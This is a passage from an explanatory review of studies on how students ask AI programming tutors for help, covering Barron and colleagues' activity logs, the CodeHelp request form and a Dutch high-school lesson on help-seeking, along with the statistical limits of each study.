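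In the code-writing row, a message can count as "productive" without showing that the student learned anything, because a student who copies a finished function and asks for the next one is continuing the task. The figures also leave out students who understand the answer and close the window, since they send no next message.

This also explains why the two teams described conversations from the same course so differently. Kobler's team classed 92% of its StudyChat sample as answer-seeking, while Abrar's found that most messages were productive. Both labels fit a student who makes progress on her assignment by asking for one answer after another.

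### What the student did before she asked

Barron and colleagues argue that the wording of a request isn't enough to show what the student did before asking, which a human tutor sitting beside the student would see. One student may ask a question after five minutes of debugging, while another asks the same question right after reading the last reply.

They therefore recorded students' typing, deletions, test runs, errors and pauses in the code editor, as well as their chats with a GPT-4o tutor that offered guiding questions and hints. The recordings covered four sessions of two introductory Python courses. GPT-4o later classified each request as guided if the student named a particular goal, problem or misunderstanding, and as dependent if the student left the tutor to work out what was wrong or what to do next, for example by pasting code without a question.

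| Before the first request | Students | Dependent first requests | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits or test runs | 31 | 97% | 97% |
| Some work | 100 | 31% | 92% |
| Long work with repeated errors | 21 | 29% | 67% |

The students who had done nothing nearly always made a dependent request, and they were also the most likely to finish. Some may have been good programmers in a hurry, and others may have relied on the tutor. Completion was measured during practice, with the tutor's help, so it doesn't show which of them learned. The researchers also chose the grouping partly because it produced different completion rates, so the last column exaggerates how well early activity predicts success.

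Still, a program that responded only to lack of effort would have targeted students who mostly finished. The third group had spent an average of nearly three minutes on the problem and had run their code about four times. They needed more direct help, and requiring everyone to try first would not have helped them.

Students' activity was a weaker guide to whether their later requests were dependent. For 46% of the later requests, students had neither edited nor run their code since the previous reply, and 74% of those requests were dependent. When students had done some work, 64% to 68% of their requests were still dependent. Some of these messages may have been short replies to the tutor's questions, which caused the same difficulty in the Khanmigo logs.

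The researchers also trained a program to predict whether the next request would be dependent, using only the student's activity in the 15 seconds before it. Given one dependent and one guided request, the program correctly ranked the dependent one as more likely to be dependent 72% of the time. The scatterplot detector did slightly better on new students but failed on a different lesson. Barron and colleagues tested their program only on a second class with the same instructor and task.

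In the experiment, GPT-4o labeled each request based on its wording, the student's code and the earlier chat, so two students with the same code and question would probably get the same label, however hard each had worked. The result shows that students' activity helps predict what they will ask, but not that a tutor who knows about that activity gives better help.

A small comparison of two classes came closer to testing that. In the afternoon class, the system added advice to the tutor's instructions based on what each student had just been doing. A student who kept asking for help without changing her code might get a suggestion to try something first. Students made no edits or test runs in 20.7% of the intervals between requests, compared with 50.0% in a morning class without this feature.

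The researchers did not assign students to the classes at random. The tutor also encouraged the activity the researchers counted, and changing one character was enough to count. Among students who used the tutor, 43.5% finished the task in the afternoon and 33.3% in the morning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with the Help Tutor, better behaviour in the logs may not mean that students learned more.

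### Changing how students ask

Another approach is to structure the request before the model answers it. Barron and colleagues describe CodeHelp, which replaced the single chat box with separate fields for the programming language, the code, the error message and a description of the problem. If something essential was missing, it prompted the student for clarification. A student using a form like this has to say what is wrong, but she can still do so without having tried to fix it.

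The Dutch high-school study by Valle Torre and colleagues tested a lesson on help-seeking instead, and it did measure unaided performance, because students took their exams with the chatbot switched off. Before the lesson, a higher share of executive requests was strongly correlated with lower midterm marks (−0.85), while the share of instrumental requests had almost no correlation with marks.

A correlation of −0.85 is very strong, but it comes from 18 students. In a comparison class of 19 at another school, the correlation with final exam marks was only −0.26 and not statistically significant. Weaker students may also ask for solutions because they can't yet frame a better question. The researchers state that executive requests were detrimental, but these data are not enough to show that.

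Executive requests fell after the lesson and the individual sessions, and the drop was statistically significant among the 14 students with data from both periods (p = 0.036). Before the lesson, students commonly hit an error, asked for a fix, edited the code and ran it successfully. Afterwards, more students consulted the chatbot when their code was already working, probably to plan the next step or clear up an idea. The comparison class had no lesson, and its requests fluctuated without a clear trend. But the two schools differed in other ways, and students who had just discussed their own messages with a researcher knew that someone was reading them.

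The change in students' requests was only loosely tied to their exam marks, as two students the researchers call Mary and Sam illustrate. Mary had often pasted in errors and asked for fixes. After the lesson she asked about general methods, and her mark rose from 7.30 to 8.65 out of 10. Before the lesson, 58% of Sam's requests were executive; afterwards, 64% were instrumental, but his mark fell from 5.50 to 4.37. The researchers think he lacked the basic knowledge he needed to benefit from better questions.
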